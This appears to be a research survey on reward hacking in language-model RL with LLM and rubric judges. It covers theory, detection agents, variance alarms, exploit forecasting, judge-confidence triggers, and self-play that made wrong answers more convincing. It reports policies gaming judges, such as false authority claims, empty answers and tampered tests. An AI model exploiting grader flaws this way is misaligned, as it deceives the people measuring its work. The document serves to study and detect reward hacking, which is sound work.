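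A rubric judge also gives a verdict on each criterion, which a single score does not provide. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade answers every 20 training steps, and measures the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. A developer who regrades high-scoring answers this way can see which parts of the score were unearned.

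### Why errors at the top do the most damage

Even if a high score is weak evidence of hacking, there is a good reason to check high-scoring answers first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a judge's errors among its highest-scored answers matter far more than its errors elsewhere. Their argument starts from a standard result about training that maximizes reward $r$ while penalizing drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy is

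$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is an answer and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An undeserved high score gets a large factor, while an error among low scores hardly matters because those answers become rare anyway.

To measure the effect, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that both the true quality of the starting policy's answers and the judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $t(u)$ be the true quality of answers that the judge scores at $u$. The average true quality after training is then a weighted mean of $t(u)$, with weights $w(u)$ that add up to 1:

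$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, t(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the top tenth of scores carries about 40% of the weight in this average, and the bottom tenth about 0.4%. A perfect judge would raise average quality from 0.50 to 0.81. If the judge instead swaps the scores of the best and worst tenths of answers and grades the other 80% correctly, average quality falls to 0.45, lower than before training.

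Smaller mistakes show the same asymmetry. The loss is about 0.0003 if the judge swaps the scores of the two lowest tenths, but about 0.016, some 55 times as much, if it swaps those of the two highest. In calculations with other error patterns, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a judge that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon approaches the best achievable result as training moves further from the starting policy.

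The theorem assumes that true quality determines the score, so answers of equal quality always score the same. This limits how well it applies to hacking, because a judge biased towards a style scores two equally good answers differently. The general point still holds, because the exponential factor in the first formula doesn't depend on this assumption. However, GRPO follows that formula only loosely.

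Zhang, Wang and colleagues' remedy is to improve the rubric where it matters most, in distinguishing between very good answers. They collect strong answers from other models, score them with the current rubric and give the top two to GPT-4.1, which writes criteria that tell them apart. They then repeat the process. In one medical example, two answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

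They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On medical prompts, the policy's win rate against the stronger Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined using several varied pairs of strong answers. On finance prompts, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

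GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and determined the win rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one model for both so that the rubric writer and evaluator would have the same preferences, but this may inflate the method's results. The score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, so the gain wasn't confined to GPT-4.1's preferences.

The refined rubrics were still unreliable for strong answers. On pairs of strong answers, the judge's scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before refinement and 47.9% after. On weaker pairs, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Ties counted as errors, so results below 50% mean that the scores often failed to identify the better answer, not necessarily that they favored the worse one. Refinement also addresses confusion between great and excellent answers, which is the less harmful mistake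 in the calculation above. It may not catch a poor answer that claims to meet every new criterion.

### What a high score is evidence of

A judge's score combines quality and error, and which contributes more to the highest scores depends on how extreme the errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the true quality of answers above a score threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. If error is independent of quality and extremely large errors are rare enough, average quality also rises without limit. If error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are comparatively common, average quality falls back to what it would be with no selection, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error.

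Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested, and a rubric score that can't exceed 1 rules out the extreme case. But they think the independence assumption fails in practice. Reward hacking is an obvious example, because a policy can learn to produce the errors.

High scores can be the most reliable ones when the answers are ordinary. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten answers to each of 164 programming problems and compared a reward model's scores with whether the code worked. Scores above 0.8 were more reliable than mid-range scores. The overall fit between scores and correctness was about the same after a full training run as before it, with $R^2$ of 0.876 and 0.886 (1 would be a perfect fit). They calculated $R^2$ from averages over answers with similar scores, which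 can hide individual failures.

This seems to contradict the code-gaming result, where 303 of 305 high-scoring answers were hacked. The main difference is probably that Beigi and colleagues had trained their policy specifically to find the reward model's mistakes, in a setting where it could alter the tests. A high score is therefore evidence of quality when the policy has no exploit, but becomes weaker evidence as the policy learns one. A developer can't tell from the score alone whether the policy has learned an exploit.

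### Clipping rewards

Reward clipping limits how much any answer can gain, without identifying which answers are hacked. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several limits while training Gemma2-2B with a learned reward model and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older training method than GRPO. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the reward reduced hacking, since the policy could no longer gain by pushing scores higher.

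Fu and colleagues tested a moving limit by clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean. The resulting policy won 0.0% of comparisons with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, while the policy trained without clipping won 0.1%. Clipping probably failed because the mean rises as the policy hacks the reward model, which raises the limit too. But movement alone can't be the problem, because rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum gave a win rate of 67.0%. That method also changes with the run, but it keeps rewards between 0 and 1.

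Clipping can also work on single steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes policies that collected reward from a process reward model by repeating themselves. The paper's fix caps each step's score at a threshold and then subtracts the threshold. No step can then earn more than zero, so adding steps can't raise the total.

Capping the reward makes good answers indistinguishable. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured the effect of a cap in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), while steering a model's output without retraining it. The cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96 with one steering method and raised it from 3.26 to 3.29 with another. Rewards built around a separate threshold for each prompt gave averages of 3.37 and 3.40. The same reward model steered the output and scored it, so these averages can't rule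 out hacking, although GPT-4 also favoured the prompt-specific version.

### Fixed and percentile thresholds

If scores rise during training, a fixed score threshold flags more answers, whether the cause is learning or hacking. A percentile threshold computed from the current batch and set to flag the top 5% of 256 answers flags about 13 at every step, however many are hacked. If 2% of the answers are hacked, its precision can't exceed 40%, and if 42% are hacked, it can't catch more than about 12% of them. It is useful for keeping the number of audits constant, but you can't tell from the number of flags when hacking began.

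A developer can also set a fixed percentile threshold using audited honest answers collected before training. A threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores starts with a false-positive rate of 5%, which rises as honest answers improve. Percentile thresholds also require a prompted judge to give enough distinct scores. If a tenth of answers get full marks, no threshold can pick out the top 5%.

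Comparing answers to the same prompt removes one source of false alarms, since a score of 0.9 may be routine on an easy question and surprising on a hard one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looks for exploits by showing a language model the higher- and lower-scored answers to each prompt and asking it for serious flaws that appear only in the higher-scored ones. The model must describe each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single answer, and may return an empty list. The penalty then depends on the flaw, so an honest answer can keep its high score.

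*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training models that use tools, also bases its penalty on something other than the score. It caps the judge's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the passages the model retrieved. The check takes little compute and doesn't penalize well-sourced answers, but a policy could probably evade it by repeating a few words from the passages.

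## Finding the start of hacking from training logs: the CHERRL experiments

A score threshold applies to single answers, but a developer also needs to know when a run went wrong so they can return to an earlier checkpoint. Methods for finding that moment are hard to test because nobody knows when hacking began in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with CHERRL, the training environment in which they added a known bias to a judge.

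### Runs with a planted bias

In CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades each answer against the rubric and a second copy looks for one chosen feature. The training reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions). In six of the eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus. It never did so with warm closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, probably, they suggest, because it rarely produced those features to begin with.

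"Clean" means only that the score lacks the planted bonus. Qwen3.5-27B may have biases of its own, and the policy can exploit those in the same run. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The planted biases hurt performance, though a developer would not always have noticed. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and clean training on VerInstruct raised that to 33.3, while the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the three hacked policies scored 44.4 and 43.2, so a developer who compared them only with the untrained model would have seen a small improvement.

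### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking from two measurements at each training step. The first is the average gap between the biased and the clean reward. The bonus is 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it. The second is the percentage of high-scoring answers (biased reward of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern for the shortcut. They average both measurements over five steps and take the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds.

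Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the CHERRL experiments used all 12 pairings of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each pair gives a date for the start of hacking. The most common date is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Reference onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
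|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Most of the intervals are narrow, but the hacking in the format run has no sharp beginning. The policy gradually adopted the three-part structure over more than 100 steps, so the starting point depends on how much of that structure counts as hacking.

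The rule also doesn't use the clean reward, so the onset it identifies shows only that the shortcut has spread. A policy can pass both thresholds while its answers are still improving, which doesn't yet count as hacking under Wang and colleagues' definition.

The odds ratio in the last column helps explain why some shortcuts spread much earlier than others. It compares how often the feature appeared in good answers (clean score above 0.5) and in the rest during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each dataset, the higher the ratio, the earlier the onset. This is plausibly because training reinforces everything in a good answer, including incidental features. Self-praise was initially more common in weaker answers and took more than 450 steps to spread. Each combination was run only once, so the pattern could be partly luck.

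### Detectors that read the logs

Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the logs of the six hacked runs, but not the clean reward or the bonus. Each detector had to identify the step at which hacking began.

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading answers, running Python and tracking hypotheses. It typically compares early answers with late ones, guesses a shortcut, measures how common it is at various training steps, and then narrows the search to the steps where it becomes common. The researchers also gave the logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on three Claude models and on Qwen3.5-plus.

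The simplest detectors were two fixed monitors. Each read three answers, with their reasoning, at 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. One also received the scores.

The table gives each detector's error in training steps. A minus sign means that it named a step before the reference onset.

| Detector | HealthBench closings | HealthBench words | HealthBench self-praise | VerInstruct words | VerInstruct format | VerInstruct self-praise | Average size |
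|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | +7 | −5 | −6 | +16 | +82 | +4 | 20 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | +15 | −15 | −1 | +41 | +84 | +11 | 28 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | +23 | +5 | +14 | +104 | +40 | +12 | 33 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 | +2 | −14 | +102 | +136 | −15 | 45 |
| Claude Code, Opus | +22 | +19 | −10 | +35 | −180 | −8 | 46 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | +33 | +9 | −302 | +34 | +30 | +12 | 70 |
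| Fixed monitor | missed | missed | missed | +53 | −18 | −146 | 72 (3 runs) |
| Fixed monitor with scores | missed | missed | missed | +74 | −38 | −188 | 100 (3 runs) |

The best constant guess, chosen with hindsight, would be off by 161 steps on average, so the agents clearly found useful information in the logs. RHDA's advantage over the general agents is less certain. With the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA's average error was 20 steps and Claude Code's was 33, but the whole difference comes from the run with particular words on VerInstruct. Over the other five runs, Claude Code's errors add up to 94 steps and RHDA's to 104. If only errors outside the reference interval count, RHDA does better, with a total of 11 steps over all six runs compared with 80 for Claude Code.

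Both fixed monitors missed every HealthBench run. A single medical answer that ends by inviting further questions looks polite, and only a comparison with earlier answers shows that the policy now ends most of them that way. The monitor that received scores dated the start of hacking less accurately than the one without them in all three runs it detected, but the dates were too unstable to show that scores do harm. When Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation, the standard deviation of the dates was roughly 160 steps without scores and 120 with them, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

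A detector can date the start of hacking accurately and still misidentify the exploit. RHDA on Qwen3.5-397B was one step off in the HealthBench self-praise run, but it attributed the hacking to a formatting template. In the same run, Claude Code on Haiku chose step 158 because answers were getting longer, an error of 302 steps against the reference onset. But if the clean judge itself favoured length, the agent may have detected a real exploit that CHERRL's rule can't date.

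The biggest gap in the evaluation is that all six logs came from runs with hacking. A detector that always reports hacking would therefore not be penalized, and no false-positive rate can be calculated. Wang and colleagues had suitable runs for measuring one, since they had also trained policies without a planted bias and had two runs in which the policy never found the bonus.

The detectors also read each log after training had finished, so they could compare early answers with late ones. This makes the task easier than raising an alarm at step 120 of a live run. One agent in a development trial compared little more than the first and last checkpoints, and named the last, step 631, as the start of a shortcut that had begun at step 116. Searching a finished log is still useful for choosing a checkpoint to return to, and RHDA does it for about $0.05 per run, which is very little compared with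 the cost of training.

### Tracking quality with a second judge

A developer has no clean reward to subtract, but can estimate one by having a stronger judge periodically regrade the model's answers, as in *Rubric Dropout*. In that paper, Qwen3-8B was trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of prompts outside the training data. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

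The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of hacking, because a stricter judge gives lower scores to honest answers too. It is better evidence if the reference judge's scores fall while the other judge's rise, because a judge that is always 30 points stricter lowers the whole curve without changing its direction. However, the reference judge's errors can change as the policy changes. If it penalizes long answers and the policy starts writing them, its scores fall even when the content is just as good.

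In the medical run, the late average was only 3 points below the peak, and the peak was partly luck because it was the highest of about 30 measurements. The decline is clearer in a matching run on science questions, where the reference score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By the end of that run, every answer was hitting the length limit, so a chart of answer length would also have shown that something was wrong.

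Mahmoud and colleagues used three reference judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to reduce their dependence on any one of them. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both domains, with no upward trend.

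This share is a good measure of what the policy gains from the judge's mistakes, but it doesn't show when hacking began. It was already 39% at the first measurement, and it can rise without any new hacking, because once real improvement slows, mistakes make up more of the credit still being added. The evidence that quality fell comes from a separate measurement on HealthBench, where the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

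A reference score peaks when the harm from hacking begins to outweigh the gains from whatever the policy is still learning, and the shortcut may have been spreading for some time by then. The peak is useful for choosing which checkpoint to keep, but the earlier onset date in CHERRL is better for finding out which shortcut the policy learned.

A reference judge is also expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Grading all 1,000 HealthBench-Hard prompts every 20 steps requires an average of 50 reference grades per training step, which cost as much as about 1,000 grades from the training judge. A run with 256 answers per step would therefore spend roughly four times as much on the reference judge as on the training judge, so a developer would probably want a smaller sample. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts.

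They also tested a measure that needs no second judge. For each prompt, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A $\Delta$ near zero means that the policy, without seeing the rubric, already writes the kind of answer it would write if it could read it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, but this is limited evidence because any two curves that climb and then level off will correlate strongly. The closeness of the peaks is better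 evidence, although 100 steps is a wide margin in runs whose quality peaked around step 200.

### Alarms based on reward variance

Most developers don't have a planted bias or a panel of judges, and some rely on statistics that the training run already produces. rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for an open-source monitoring tool, describes an alarm based on the variance of rewards across a batch. After 50 warm-up steps, the tool measures a baseline variance over 20 steps. It issues a warning if the variance later exceeds three times the baseline, and a critical alert at six times. The idea is that variance jumps when some answers exploit a flaw and others don't. The tool also runs a statistical test for whether the rewards form two clusters.

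The page gives no accuracy figures, such as recall or false-positive rate, for either check. The tutorial in rlwatch's documentation demonstrates a different problem, a collapse in the randomness of the policy's output. Some arithmetic shows where the variance alarm would work poorly.

Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04, and a share $p$ of answers earns CHERRL's bonus of 0.5 regardless of quality. The variance becomes

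$$0.04 + 0.25\,p(1-p)$$

The variance peaks at about 0.10, or 2.6 times the baseline, when half the answers are hacked, so it never triggers the warning. When every answer is hacked, the variance is back at 0.04.

The variance alarm works even less well with pass/fail rewards, because their variance can't exceed 0.25. In Su's run, the share of accepted HotpotQA answers rose from about 30% to 95%. If the training rewards moved the same way, their variance would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.05. Real progress, however, can set off the alarm. A policy that goes from solving 2% of problems to solving 10% raises the variance from about 0.02 to 0.09, more than four times the baseline. The documentation does recommend a higher multiplier for pass/fail rewards. The cluster test has a similar weakness, since these rewards form two clusters from the first step.

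rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* acknowledges that slow exploitation may not raise the variance, and offers another alarm for it. This one fires when the average reward moves in one direction for a set number of consecutive steps and the total change is large enough. A steadily rising average is also what a successful run looks like.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends watching for the opposite change, a collapse of the reward's standard deviation towards zero, as an early warning. It says most failed runs show signs on such charts 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Both recommendations can be right, because a spreading exploit can first raise the variance and then lower it. Legitimate learning can also cause either change, so a change in variance is at most a reason to read some answers.

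### Forecasting the exploit before training

Lyu and colleagues, whose planted exploits suggested an explanation for Su's run, calculated the product of their two rates before training and used it as a forecast. To get the judge's error rate $f$, they submitted each pattern, such as an answer consisting only of "Thought process:", as the answer to 471 mathematical problems and counted how often the judge accepted it. To get the policy's rate $p$, they sampled 4,000 answers and counted how often the pattern appeared. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training is

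$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times f$$

In one run, the policy produced a false claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") in 2.13% of answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted empty explanations 90% of the time, but the policy produced them in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, even though the judge accepted empty explanations more often.

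The table shows how many times each measure correctly named the first exploit.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's error rate alone | Policy's rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 reruns with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with only two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows overstate the advantage of exposure over the single rates, because Lyu and colleagues chose those runs so that the measures would disagree. The main runs are a fairer comparison. Ordinary judge accuracy was a worse guide than either rate. In one comparison on hard prompts, a judge with 97.9% accuracy on the policy's own answers was exploited in all three runs, while the model it was made from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three.

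Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin: the step number was about 280 divided by the exposure. Lyu and colleagues count exploitation as having begun when the share of wrong answers that use the pattern and pass the judge has risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. For the claim of authority, the forecast was step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. In the later runs, all nine exploits that they correctly identified in advance began within their forecast ranges. However, the ranges are wide, and in the runs with two patterns, exploitation always began earlier than the central forecast.

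The forecast covers only the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use the first exploit, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can score above the group's average.

A more serious limitation is that the developer must already know the patterns. Lyu and colleagues took theirs from published lists and had to fine-tune the model to produce them, because the original model had done so in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without this fine-tuning, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps. Nobody has shown that exposure can predict an exploit that appears on no list, such as the formatting style in Su's run.

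The timing formula probably won't carry over to other training setups either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to write code and found that the initial rate of hacking doesn't determine when hacking becomes dominant. The timing varied substantially with the training recipe, and even between repeated runs of the same recipe. They therefore predict a range of times, using a simulator fitted to a handful of smaller training runs. They also simulated different arrangements of the same coding tasks and found some that allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without hacking.

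## Judge probability: does a deceived judge show doubt?

The CHERRL detectors used answers and scores. A judge also computes a probability for each verdict, which most training runs discard. If that probability is split almost evenly between verdicts on hacked answers, a developer could use it to flag them with almost no extra computation. The closest experiments either measure a judge's confidence on ordinary mistakes or study hacked answers without recording confidence, so the evidence that this would work is indirect.

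### From tokens to a probability

Before producing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose a judge must say whether an answer is correct. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, and the other 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't verdicts, such as "The". The developer keeps the two verdicts and rescales them:

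$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.08} = 0.90$$

The verdict is "Yes" and the judge probability is 0.90.

This number depends partly on how the question lists the options. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* therefore asks each question with the options in both orders and averages the results. If the reversed order gives 0.70, the average is 0.80. The paper then corrects the average with a formula fitted to 1,024 answers whose correctness was known:

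$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

Here $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ is its inverse, which turns any number back into a probability. For an ordinary judge with 27 billion parameters, the fit gave $a = 0.718$ and $b = -0.799$. With these values, a probability of 0.80 becomes about 0.55, which is close to chance.

For numerical scores, the standard deviation of the scores, weighted by their probabilities, describes a judge's doubt better than the probability of its most probable score. If a judge scoring from 1 to 9 puts 0.50 on 8 and 0.45 on 7, its most probable score has a probability of only 0.50, yet the judge has little doubt that the answer is good. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that using the mean of the distribution as the final score, instead of the most probable score,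 gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons.

### Judges that reason first, and judges behind an interface

A judge that writes a critique before its verdict can seem certain even when a different critique would have reversed the verdict. Suppose that, for one answer, a judge writes a favourable critique 70% of the time and then accepts with probability 0.99. The other 30% of the time, it writes an unfavourable critique and accepts with probability 0.02. Its overall probability of accepting is about 0.70, but a developer who samples only one critique will see either 0.99 for "accept" or 0.98 for "reject".

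Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this loss of doubt. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the standard deviation of its verdicts averaged 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. Almost every verdict after reasoning was therefore close to certain, but roughly a tenth were wrong (accuracy was 88.6%). Reasoning reduced the spread for both judges they measured and in every grading format.

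A developer could recover the probability by asking for a verdict without reasoning, but this may make the judge easier to fool. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that the small model Qwen3-4B resisted every tested bias better when it reasoned first. But reasoning didn't always improve accuracy. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, judges that gave numerical scores did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons when the mean score was used.

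A commercial judge's interface may return only text, or only the probabilities of a few top tokens. The developer can then ask the judge to state its confidence in words, but this is a weak substitute for verdict probability. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on human preferences between chatbot answers, using two Qwen3 models as judges. Stated confidence separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUC of 0.57 and 0.60, compared with 0.64 and 0.71 for verdict probability. After the judges were fine-tuned on judging tasks, verdict probability rose to about 0.73, while stated confidence fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

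The other substitute is to grade each answer repeatedly and count the verdicts, which can also reveal doubt that doesn't show in a single critique. But with 20 gradings, an estimate of 0.7 still has a standard error of about 0.1, and the grading takes 20 times as much work.

### What the trigger depends on

Only accepted answers matter here, because rejected ones earn no reward. The trigger is useful if the judge's probability $q$ falls below the threshold more often for hacked answers than for honest ones:

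$$P(q < \tau_q \mid \text{hacked, accepted}) > P(q < \tau_q \mid \text{honest, accepted})$$

If $q$ is low less often for hacked answers than for honest ones, a trigger that flags low $q$ finds fewer hacks than a random check of the same number of answers. Suppose a judge accepts 200 answers, 40 of them hacked, and $q$ is below 0.8 for 15% of the honest answers but only 5% of the hacked ones. A trigger at 0.8 then flags 24 honest answers and 2 hacked ones, while a random check of 26 answers would find about five hacked ones.

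There is good reason to expect this reversal in some runs. If the training code samples each verdict from the judge's probabilities, a wrong answer with a 0.6 probability of acceptance receives an average reward of 0.6, and one with a 0.99 probability receives 0.99. Training favours the second, so hacked answers drift away from the range that the trigger flags. Using the probability itself as the reward has the same effect. If the code always takes the most probable verdict, both answers receive a reward of 1, and the pressure towards higher probabilities is weaker. The trigger is therefore most likely to work when the reward does not depend on the judge's probability.

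*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* and Lyu and colleagues found that judges also accept answers with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark, but acceptance rates don't measure how probable the judge considered each verdict. Su's regrading experiment comes closest to measuring this on hacked answers, and it suggested that GPT-4o was highly confident in most of its verdicts. That is evidence against the trigger, though it comes from a single run.

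A developer can test the condition directly by auditing a random sample of accepted answers and comparing the judge's probabilities for the hacked and honest ones. With 50 hacked and 150 honest answers, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.05 when the true value is near 0.5, which is small enough to distinguish a useful trigger from a useless one.

### Self-play that made wrong answers more convincing

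*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model against its own judgments and compared the results with correct answers that the judge never received. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then graded each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and Zhou counted a score of at least 0.5 as acceptance. For each question, Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

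Across three runs, the share of answers accepted on the full test of 1,319 questions rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. On a smaller audit set of 128 questions, Zhou held the original judge fixed and found that the rate at which it accepted wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%. Since the judge hadn't changed, the answers must have become more convincing. They also became shorter on average, so the model wasn't simply padding them.

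The judge was already poor before training. By Zhou's figures, about 72% of the answers it accepted then were wrong, compared with about 79% after training. It accepted roughly 96% of correct answers both times, so training nearly removed the difference in how it treated correct and wrong answers. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's errors didn't increase.

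The effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. If accuracy is $a$, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed $1 - a$, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. When the policy could reason step by step, accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The result also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

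Zhou tried several ways of making the same judge more careful:

| How Qwen3-4B graded | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, before training | 65% |
| Ordinary prompt, after training | 89% |
| Told to solve the problem and reject when uncertain | 72% |
| Had to write its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without the policy's answer | about 1% |

The last row comes from the full test set, where the blind judge also accepted 97% of correct answers. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should be at most about 7%.

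Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the policy's answer, but extra reasoning may explain part of it. In the Gemma experiments, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match exactly, so it would not work directly for essays or medical advice. The judge must also be able to solve the task. On programming problems, making the judge write its own solution first helped Qwen3-8B but made Qwen3-1.7B worse.

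#### Did the deceived judge show doubt?

Zhou reports neither token probabilities nor the distribution of the written scores, so we can't tell whether the deceived judge showed doubt. A score of 0.6 could have indicated doubt, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would have counted as acceptance, just like a score of 1. Zhou does say that none of the fixed thresholds tested separated hacked answers from correct ones. If those included thresholds on the written score, raising the acceptance threshold wouldn't have worked either.

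The instruction to reject when uncertain provides some indirect evidence of whether the judge had doubts. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, down from 89%, so in most cases any doubt it had was too weak to change the verdict. The drop may reflect doubt about the answers it newly rejected, or the instruction may just have made it stricter with everything. Zhou doesn't report how many correct answers the judge rejected under this prompt, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

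Persuasive reasoning can make a judge accept more wrong answers, even without any training. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judges that received only an answer with judges that also received the reasoning behind it. On one set of answers, about 36% of them correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 64% without the reasoning and 94% with it. The paper's other figures imply that it accepted about 57% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 91% with it. The paper calls these mistakes "overconfidence" but doesn't measure the judge's probabilities.

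### Calibration while the policy changes

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* did record probabilities throughout training. Its judge, built by the authors' own company, adds a trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter model and, without writing any text, returns a probability that the answer is correct. The paper compared this judge with the ordinary one described above, which used the same underlying model, question and correction procedure but took its probabilities from the tokens. Each judge supplied the reward in a separate run that trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps. The paper also checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key, but these checks didn't affect the reward.

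The paper measures calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of judge probability. It takes the difference between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each band, then averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers per band. This calibration error was 0.074 for the company's judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. Their AUCs for separating correct from incorrect answers were 0.956 and 0.943, respectively.

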